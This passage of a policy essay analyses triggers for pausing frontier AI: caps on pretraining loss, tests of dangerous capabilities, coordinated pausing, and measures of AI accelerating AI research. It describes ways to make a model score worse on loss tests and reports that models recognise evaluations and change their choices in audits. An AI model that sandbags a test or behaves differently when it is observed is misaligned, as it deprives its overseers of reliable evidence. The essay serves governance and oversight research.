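If the limit were 0.70, a model would breach it by scoring lower. Neither model would do so on the even mixture, but Model A would on the mixture that is mostly code. The parties would therefore need to set the proportions of the mixture as well as the limit. The philosopher Toby Ord raised the related worry that recent models may score well on code in OpenAI's figures because developers now train them on more of it.

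The test also needs enough text to measure the loss precisely. If the loss on individual tokens had a standard deviation of 1.5, a test on 10,000 independent tokens would have a standard error of 0.015, too large to distinguish a loss of 0.68 from 0.70 reliably. A million independent tokens would reduce the standard error to 0.0015. OpenAI admits that its own held-out set is small.

Companies are tempted to train on the questions in an ordinary AI test to raise their scores, but under a loss limit, a company that knows the test text in advance has a reason to make its model predict that text badly. A model that has accidentally seen the text will predict it unusually well and may set off a false alarm. The text therefore has to stay secret from developers until the test, and ideally should be written after the model finishes training.

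This year's sample of fresh text may be easier to predict than last year's. The evaluators could correct for any difference by running an old reference model on each new sample, much as the two nuclear powers needed explosions of known yield to calibrate their seismic readings.

OpenAI's private code could not be the common text for the test, because its rivals would have to see the code or trust OpenAI to run the test. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a reasonable third party could make a shared dataset fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). That seems right for American companies, but the US and Chinese governments would first have to agree on the third party.

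### Improvement after pretraining

The most serious objection is that the measure stops at the end of pretraining. Kaplan set OpenAI's published losses beside Anthropic's internal index of capability, on which a higher score is better. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the figures:

| OpenAI model | Loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
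| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's models show a smaller mismatch between loss and capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) observes of GPT-4o and o3 in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws based on the scale of pretraining would weaken as companies turned to having models reason for longer during use.

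Vladimir Ivanov, in work done at the research group Aether, estimated how large this gap is in general (Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, November 2026). He collected 19 reasoning models with published files ("open-weight" models), released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the loss of each one's base model on text written after its training data ended. He adjusted the losses for the different tokenisers. Each finished model also had a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. He then fitted a straight-line formula:

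index score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The coefficient *c*, the yearly gain among models with the same loss, came to 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so models at a fixed loss improved 6.9 ÷ 13.3 = 52% as fast (95% interval 35% to 75%). The formula fits the data well (R² = 0.90). The result is nearly the same for code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture, which is some evidence against Ord's worry about code.

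If the estimate held for the whole industry, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Over two years the best models would gain about 14 points instead of 27. Ivanov does not count this against the proposal, because progress would still slow and half speed may even be the right amount.

He is unsure whether the result applies to the closed models of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, especially under a cap that left post-training as the main way to improve. Companies would then probably move money and staff into post-training, and progress might be faster than he estimates. But post-training might also stop producing gains without better base models. Some of the improvement in his sample may have come from distilling stronger closed models, whose progress a cap would also slow. Nineteen models over 18 months are too little data to show which effect is larger.

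Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems despite the cap. Kaplan adds that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". He would combine several measures, including tests of what finished models can do. Pachocki allows for this with the phrase "and other measurements". The disagreement is over whether a limit on loss is worth adopting before the other measures are ready. Larsen and colleagues think it is, because companies could add further limits to an existing standard.

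### Making a model look worse

A company can inflate its model's loss without making the model much less useful. Ivanov, like Larsen and colleagues, gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives a probability of zero to any token containing a Z. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the model's loss is infinite, even though it could still be extremely capable.

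A subtler version would be enough. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.70, and its developer trains it to give a probability of one in a billion to a harmless 1% of tokens. Each of those tokens then has a loss of 20.7, and the average becomes

0.99 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 20.7 = 0.90

On paper the model has gone back to the level of GPT-4o.

An auditor who saw the loss token by token would notice this quickly. Larsen and colleagues would also have auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model further to recover abilities the company had hidden. They worry more about changes with a plausible research purpose. A company might train a model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in gaps, and auditors could not be sure whether a poor score on ordinary prediction was evasion. The treaty could require auditors to give every model the same brief training in ordinary prediction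 before the test.

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, considers prediction error very easy to game. Davidmanheim replies that most plausible alternatives are easier to game. *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that predicting text well is weak evidence of what an AI agent will do once it has access to other software. That is true, but Pachocki proposes prediction error as a measure of general capability, and an agreement could test behaviour separately.

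### Methods that companies discover but don't use

Under a cap, companies would keep looking for better training methods even though they couldn't fully use them. If the limit were later relaxed, or one company broke it, the accumulated improvements would allow a sudden jump in capabilities. Rivals might also steal them. Stein-Perlman thinks this is a basic flaw in limiting what models can do, and would rather cap the compute available for AI research. Larsen and colleagues accept the problem but reply that almost every way of slowing AI builds up some potential for faster progress later. They ask whether the harm from that faster progress would outweigh the benefit of the time gained now. They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research on pretraining methods.

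### Could a rival government check the number?

Prediction error could not serve as a verifiable trigger for a pause today, because each company scores itself on private code. The Rupture Brief finds no outside verifier in OpenAI's essays, though Kaplan's reply raises the idea of embedded evaluators.

A company could take the test without handing over its model. An inspector could bring sealed text to the data centre, run it through the model there and leave with only the probabilities. It would be harder to prove that the tested model is the company's best, and a company could pass by presenting a weaker one. Compute records would help inspectors detect this. If a company has just used ten times as much compute as it did for its previous model, but presents one that predicts no better, inspectors have good reason to ask what else it used the chips for.

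Checking would also be easier for the United States than for China. Anyone can measure the loss of a published base model, as Ivanov did, and several Chinese developers publish their base models, so the United States could check many of the Chinese figures without inspections. China would depend on inspections to check the American figures because the leading American companies do not publish their base models.

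Neither government could detect an undeclared model this way, because prediction error leaves no trace outside the company.

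## Tests of dangerous capabilities

Evaluators use capability tests to try to find out directly whether a model could help somebody cause a particular kind of harm, such as making a biological weapon. They give the model tasks that resemble steps towards that harm and count how many it completes. Prediction error cannot show whether a model could help with a particular harm, because it measures general ability.

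Since 2023, AI companies have based safety policies on tests of dangerous capabilities, usually through if-then commitments. If a model has a named capability, the company promises to delay development or release until certain safeguards are in place.

### Choosing what to test for

The first company policies listed dangerous capabilities without explaining how the companies had chosen them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop if-then commitments, tried to supply the missing reasoning in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024). A capability deserves a commitment, he suggests, if it meets five criteria:

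- There is a plausible account of how a model with the capability would endanger society.
- The safeguards would be difficult to put in place. If they were cheap, companies could adopt them straight away.
- Without safeguards, the damage could be enormous. Karnofsky looks for a real chance of losses above $100 billion, or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion.
- The description is precise enough to guide the design of a very hard test.
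- The capability might arrive fairly soon.

AI-assisted fraud, for example, might not meet the damage criterion, because banks could improve their defences after the first incidents, before losses grew large enough. Karnofsky's six candidates include helping an amateur make a chemical or biological weapon, finding valuable software flaws much faster, and making mass persuasion much cheaper.

Karnofsky also proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could practically run. In one, the model would guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passed might still be safe in the real world, but nobody would have a better test to settle the matter. Karnofsky thinks companies should then assume there is a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and act accordingly. Limit evals also make simpler tests easier to interpret,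 because a model that fails at something the limit eval requires would almost certainly fail the limit eval too.

### Three wordings of one threshold

The table compares how three companies describe a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The first row comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The other two use wording Karnofsky quoted in December 2024.

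| Company | Who gets help | How much help | How much harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | "significantly help" | "serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| OpenAI, as of 2024 | "anyone with basic training in a relevant field" | "meaningfully improved assistance" | A chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear "threat" |
| Google DeepMind, as of 2024 | "a non-expert" | "significantly enabling" | "severe harm compared to other means" |

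All three depend on words like "significantly" and "meaningfully". Suppose amateurs complete 30% of a laboratory exercise with a model's help and 20% without it. None of the texts specifies whether that difference is large enough.

The phrase "compared to other means" is also a problem if those means include AI models already on sale. Each new model then adds only a little to what people can do, and a long series of small improvements might never cross the threshold.

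Anthropic's higher threshold, for new kinds of weapon, avoids this by comparing the model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. It covers models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop such weapons. Footnotes explain several of the vaguer terms. The "well-resourced team" using the model might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The experts it would otherwise need might number in the hundreds worldwide, and the weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Two governments could argue much more productively about these definitions than about the word "significantly".

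### Pausing together

An if-then commitment binds only the company that makes it. In 2023, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) considered what other developers should do when one of them finds a dangerous capability. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, propose five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model turns out to have one, its developer stops work on that model and similar ones.
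3. Other developers learn of the result and stop work on similar models too.
4. The developer contains the model, studies it and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes only when the model meets a safety threshold.

The pause would cover training, release and the publication of related research, and developers would restrict access to similar models already in use. Alaga and Schuett suggest that the standard for resuming might be stricter than the standard for stopping. The stricter standard would prevent a model near the threshold from triggering repeated pauses.

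Their scheme has four versions:

| Version | What binds the developers | Who runs the tests | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Developers or a third party | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among developers | An outside auditor | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with the same auditor | That auditor | That auditor |
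| Required pausing | The law | An outside auditor | A regulator |

Alaga and Schuett find the mutual auditor especially promising because it seems achievable and applies the same tests to everyone. They think the law should eventually require pausing, because a developer bound only by contract could carry on and pay the penalty.

Competition law is the main legal difficulty. A pausing agreement would require rival companies to hold back their products, and both the EU and the United States prohibit agreements that restrict competition in harmful ways. Alaga and Schuett warn that American courts may not accept the public benefit as a defence. Companies could reduce the risk by making separate promises, by reporting a dangerous result without discussing plans to pause, or by having an auditor report it. Governments have also exempted other industries from competition law on matters of public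 importance. Most of the difficulty would disappear if governments agreed on a pause and required it by law, because companies would be obeying a regulator rather than agreeing among themselves.

Alaga and Schuett do not define the hardest part of their scheme's trigger, which is how dangerous a capability must be and how similar another model must be before its developer has to stop. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause if they find "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", though the word "sufficiently" probably made it easier to agree.

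### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The company promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without such safeguards. Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026.

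Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- **Unclear results.** Some models had come close to a threshold, but the tests could not show whether they had crossed it. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and says it weakened the case for asking other companies and governments to act.
- **Politics.** Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and were giving priority to competitiveness and growth.
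- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the highest level of security for a model's files "currently not possible".

The new policy also includes the argument that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

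In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its word. Some of them conclude that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. The timing supports the critics, because a promise to stop matters most when stopping becomes expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before it had to keep it. The company says the situation it fears, in which it pauses while careless rivals continue, "has not yet arisen".

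The argument about competition is still serious, and it is also the best argument for an agreement that binds everybody. The argument about unclear results is weaker, because Anthropic could have kept the promise and added a default outcome for inconclusive tests.

Anthropic still promises to delay development as needed if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors, or strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have effective safeguards and it does not. Both promises apply only to models that pass its threshold for automated AI research, so no finding about biological weapons now obliges the company to pause. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Both promises also require evidence about its rivals, and Anthropic admits it will often have too little. Inspections under an international agreement could supply some of that evidence.

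### What a score of 55 proves

Suppose a treaty sets the threshold at half the tasks in a test, and a model completes 55 out of 100. Those 100 tasks are a sample of all the tasks the evaluators could have set, so the score has a margin of error. At the usual 95% level,

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share of tasks completed and n is the number of tasks. Here the margin is 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 100) = 0.098, or about 10 points. The model's true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 45% to 65%, so it has not clearly crossed the threshold. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% would score 55 or more about 18% of the time.

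To reduce the margin to 5 points, the evaluators would need

n = 1.96² × 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 380 tasks

Halving the margin again would take about 1,500. That is a lot of work if specialists have to write and mark every task.

The parties also need a rule for unclear results. They could require proof of danger and pause only when the whole 95% interval lies above 50%, or require proof of safety and let work continue only when the whole interval lies below 50%.

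| Number of tasks | Lowest score that proves danger | Highest score that proves safety |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 25% |
| 100 | 60% | 40% |
| 380 | About 55% | About 45% |

The burden of proof affects what kind of test the developer wants. If the evaluators have to prove danger, a short, imprecise test helps the developer, because only a very high score would stop its work. A developer that has to prove safety has a reason to pay for a long, careful test.

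These figures assume that the tasks are independent. If the 100 tasks fall into 20 groups of five similar tasks, a model that completes one task in a group will probably complete the others. With a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the test is only as informative as 100 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 33 independent tasks, and the interval for a score of 55 widens to 38–72. A treaty should therefore specify both the number of tasks and how varied they must be.

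### How hard the evaluators try

A longer test does not help if the evaluators fail to bring out what the model can do. This work, called elicitation, may include giving the model better instructions, useful software, more time to reason or several attempts at each task. If a model has a 10% chance of completing a task in one attempt, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Whether it passes a 50% threshold depends on how many attempts the rules allow.

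Even a company that takes testing seriously can make mistakes. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. The company thought it unlikely that this had hidden much ability. But omitting such techniques lowers every score, so repeating a test the same way would not reveal the error. The wrong correction for Soviet rock similarly raised every estimate of a nuclear test's yield.

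An agreement could set a minimum effort for elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's capabilities during testing. Anthropic's first policy suggested using 1% of a model's compute for this. In 2024 the company replaced that figure with a duty to match the effort it would expect from potential attackers. The newer standard is closer to the real danger, but a rival government could more easily check a fixed amount of compute.

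A developer facing a trigger would gain from a poor score, as it would under a limit on prediction error. Alaga and Schuett note that a company running its own tests may unintentionally keep its model below the threshold. They suggest using outside auditors and questions that developers have not seen. Auditors would also have to confirm that they had tested the right model, since the version of GPT-4 that outsiders examined before its release differed from the one OpenAI released. Comparing digital fingerprints of the two models' files would show whether they were the same.

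Rival governments would also be tempted to inflate the test results of each other's models, because each would benefit if the other's model crossed the threshold and its own did not. Neither should therefore control the test alone.

### Tests that become too easy

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch AI declared the test saturated, meaning the strongest models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. The test became saturated within 14 months of its release, less time than the IAEA's Board took to send its second finding on Iran to the Security Council.

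Saturation is a particular problem when a test is much easier than causing the harm it stands for. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly. The company can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests does not show that the risk is high. It supported a large laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

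The parties to an agreement would therefore need a harder test ready before models mastered the current one. They would also have to decide what a developer may do during a slow study. If the developer may keep training, the study will always describe a model that the developer has already surpassed.

A model might become dangerous between two tests. To guard against this, Anthropic's first policy was to test whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, or every three months, and to keep a sixfold safety margin below the threshold. A model just outside the margin could then grow fourfold in effective compute before its next test and still be below the threshold. But the company found that it could not confidently predict the margin with its methods. In 2024 it lengthened the testing interval from three months to six and replaced the margin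 with informal estimates.

### Models that recognise a test

Models increasingly notice when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test in 96% of cases. These were tests of behavior rather than capability, and a model that suspects a test does not necessarily act differently.

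Anthropic's own audits suggest that models sometimes behave differently when they think they are being tested. In 43% of the audits of Mythos 5.2, an automated judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantial choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these numbers and criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

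A low score on a capability test is weaker evidence than a high one. A model may fail because it lacks the ability or because the test did not bring it out, whereas a model that completes a difficult task can do it, unless it saw the answer in training. An agreement could therefore accept a high score as final and treat a low one as provisional, to be checked against how the model performs in ordinary use.

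### The biology judgement on Mythos 5.2

In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported that the model could meaningfully help somebody with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. The model had therefore passed the lower of the company's two biology thresholds, and Anthropic released Fable 5.1, the version for general use, with extra safeguards. The company judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had not reached the higher threshold, which covers new weapons.

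Two months later it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

No test score could have settled whether the model met the higher threshold. A model meets it if it would let a team do what would otherwise require one of a few hundred specialists, and nobody can safely test that by having a team build the weapon. Experts have to judge from indirect evidence. Under Anthropic's policy, the company's own experts draft its risk reports, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve them. Outside review is required only in limited circumstances.

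A Chinese official would have little reason to accept Anthropic's word about Mythos 5.2, even though Anthropic may well be right, and an American official would have little reason to accept a Chinese company's word. An agreement could appoint experts from both countries and ask each for the probability that a model has crossed the threshold. The pause would begin if their estimates exceeded an agreed level, which the parties could derive from the harm of pausing unnecessarily and the harm of failing to pause when a model has crossed the threshold.

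The rule for combining the experts' answers could determine whether a pause starts. Suppose five experts give probabilities of 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. The median is 10% and the average is about 15%, so if the agreed level were 12%, using the average would start a pause and using the median would not. An advantage of the median is that one expert who holds an extreme view or follows a government's instructions cannot move it far.

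### The indicator closest to the danger

The best argument for capability tests is that they measure something much closer to the harm than compute or prediction error. A good capability test would catch a dangerous model regardless of its size or whether its abilities came from pretraining, post-training or imitation of a stronger model. It would also show which safeguards the model needs.

A clear test result could also persuade sceptical politicians. If amateurs repeatedly completed a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon, but only with a model's help, that would be harder to dismiss than a count of computing operations. Anthropic hoped its thresholds would create this kind of agreement, and blames ambiguous results for the fact that they didn't. That is a reason to invest in harder tests now, while there is still time to agree on what counts as passing.

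Capability tests have already led to action. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse, at what it considers a reasonable cost. When it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the relevant safeguards as a precaution. Uncertainty was enough to justify safeguards at that cost, but the company later cited it as a reason to give up its promise to pause. Governments could likewise respond to an unclear score with stricter safeguards and a harder test, and require stronger evidence before a general pause.

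## Measures of how far AI is building AI

Slow capability tests become a bigger problem if AI speeds up the research that produces new models. Suppose a dangerous capability is 12 months away at the current pace. If the pace doubles, governments have six months to act on a warning, and if it doubles again they have three.

This loss of warning time is the main reason to write a trigger on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. In September 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, named it as his first concern, writing that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. Some academics are unconvinced. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, accusing the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train".

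*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI companies have for years used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other, which Amodei calls "full RSI", each model would build its successor without human intervention or understanding. AI cannot do that yet, though he thinks it may be able to soon. A trigger therefore has to specify a point on this spectrum, and somebody has to measure where each company is on it.

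### Four measures of one company

The first two figures in the table are Anthropic's own. The last two come from METR, the AI evaluation nonprofit, which examined the company between August and October 2026.

| Measure | Figure for Anthropic | What it counts | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Over 90% in September | Share of code contributions that Claude wrote | More code does not always make better models |
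| Research | 26% in August | Share of research and development that Claude led, under human supervision | Anthropic's own models did the rating |
| Staff opinion | About 12 times faster in October | Employees' estimates of their own speed | People judge their own speed badly |
| Overall progress | About twice the earlier rate in October | Growth in models' test scores | It depends on the baseline and on which tests count |

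**Code** is the easiest to count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as much code per engineer as in 2021–2025. The company's October securities filing puts daily output per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times its 2024 level, but nobody claims that Anthropic's models are improving 45 times as fast. The share of code written by AI is also easy to manipulate, because engineers could submit a model's work under their own names.

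**The research share** is closer to what a trigger needs, and it rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. But a new rating model could change the figure without any change in the research. The share also says little by itself about speed. If AI did a share *s* of the work in no time, and people did the rest as slowly as before, then

maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s)

With *s* at 26%, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast. If writing code used to take 30% of researchers' time and AI now does 90% of it, that saves 27% of their time, and research goes at most 1.37 times as fast. A code share of 90% and a research share of 26% could therefore describe almost the same situation. The formula leaves out experiments that people would not otherwise have tried. One Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some ideas because each took a day or two to set up.

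**Staff opinion** is the weakest of the four measures. The figure of 12 comes from informal polls in which employees voted with emoji. METR's review (2026) had already found that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests having an outside party run such surveys.

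Experiments can test whether people are right about how much AI speeds up their work. In an early-2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. When METR (2026) repeated the work with later tools, some of the original programmers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but neither result ruled out zero effect. The true gain could be much larger, because the sample left out some of the programmers and tasks that AI might have helped most. An AI company would face a similar problem if its best researchers refused to work without AI during a trial.

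Evaluators can also test models on research directly. Fist and Khan describe an open problem in AI safety on which Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, against 23% for two human researchers given similar time. A sample of two people is too small to base a threshold on. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities were also getting harder to measure.

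### How METR arrived at "twice as fast"

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses how quickly the company's models are improving, regardless of how its staff divide the work with AI. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked on it for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the work. They saw test scores for unreleased models but did not test those models themselves.

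METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Rate of progress after October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

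The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the wider range comes from different assumptions about how hard the tests are, most of which fit the data about equally well. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which may make the later rise look steeper. If the index now gained 19 points a year, the ratio would be 1.9 with a baseline of 10 points a year, but 1.4 with a baseline of 13.5. A treaty would therefore have to specify the baseline period, as the Montreal Protocol did with 1986.

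METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It attributes about 80% of it to AI, but calls this a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to 1.8 times its earlier level. A trigger set at a doubling "due to AI" could be met or unmet on the same evidence, depending on whether it counted the whole increase or only AI's part.

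Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. METR would normally publish the rest of its reasoning, but Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump followed by progress at the usual rate. With the internal models included, a lasting acceleration looks much more likely. A foreign government that tracked only released models could therefore fail to notice that the trigger condition had been met.

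### Anthropic's own threshold is already in dispute

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the two conditions for meeting it. Overall progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The cause must also plausibly be AI rather than more compute or other inputs.

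In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up research by a factor of less than two. According to Brinsa, an unpublished version gave a central estimate of just under two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above two "plausible". METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already passed it.

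These measurements are too rough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Because METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, the trigger would be unmet if evaluators had to prove that progress had doubled, and met if the company had to prove that it had not. Anthropic could have settled this in advance by stating in its policy who bears the burden of proof.

The word "speed-up" needs a definition too. Cotra reasons that if overall progress doubles while compute grows as before, the methods for training models must be improving two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, which AI does not supply. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally,

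progress in methods = √(labour × compute for experiments)

With compute fixed, labour must rise fourfold to double overall progress and ninefold to triple it. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra guesses that AI now multiplies researchers' labour by about ten. This is close to the results of the staff polls, though she calls the guess very uncertain. By her estimate, AI passed the threshold "AI makes research twice as fast" long ago if it refers to labour, but only recently if it refers to overall progress.

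### Amodei's September plan and November principles

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. With today's models, he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

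In November he turned the plan into five principles for a law on companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists them:

- Companies would assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government or licensed testers could block a release or internal training.
- Evaluators would work inside each company.
- A waiting period would limit how soon a new model could help build the next.
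- Capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of models without matching gains in safety and security.

The last principle comes closest to a trigger for a pause, because it has both an indicator (capability) and a consequence (a block on training). But "matching" safety to capability requires a common scale for the two. Evaluators have indexes of capability, but nobody has an equivalent for safety or security. A law could avoid this problem by listing specific protections for each level of capability, such as a security standard for the model's files. It would also have to specify how a company shows, before training a model, that the model's safety will keep pace with its capability.

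In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. Anthropic's withdrawal of its earlier promise to pause supports the second point. The first is less convincing after the November essay, because Amodei would let states pass stricter laws and would keep companies liable for harm even if they had followed the rules. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with Amodei's positions on state laws and liability but still considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

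### How much a waiting period delays

Amodei's proposed wait would last 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version in November as an experiment. The version in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) is stricter about what a company may do during the wait.

| | Amodei's proposed law | Anthropic's experiment | annawang's proposal |
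|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60–90 days at first | 14 days | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 |
| Models covered | Those with "significantly greater capabilities" | Each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" | Those "substantially more capable" than the last model to finish its wait |
| Prohibited use | Enhancing the capabilities of future frontier models | Research aimed at making future models more capable | Any internal use except safety testing |

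A wait costs a company less time than its length suggests, because researchers carry on with the previous model. If research goes *r* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, the time lost on each new model is

wait × (1 − 1/r)

If the new model makes research 20% faster (*r* = 1.2), a 14-day wait delays research by about two days and a 60-day wait delays it by 10. If the model makes research twice as fast, the delays are seven and 30 days. A wait of the same length therefore delays research more as each new model contributes more to it.

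Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran both versions through the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. In the model, the 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and the 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. (Lifland's estimate of two weeks for the shorter wait was for an earlier milestone, the full automation of AI research.) These figures are speculative, but even the longer wait produced a delay well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

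Häggström calculates that if six generations of models remain before people lose control, 14 days for each would total 84 days. He also objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait without guarantees that competitors will do the same. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) describes the gap between 14 and 60 days as a sign of pressure from investors. Anthropic has also accepted a six-week delay to its next pretraining run and a pause in general releases of new frontier models.

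### Testing the wording

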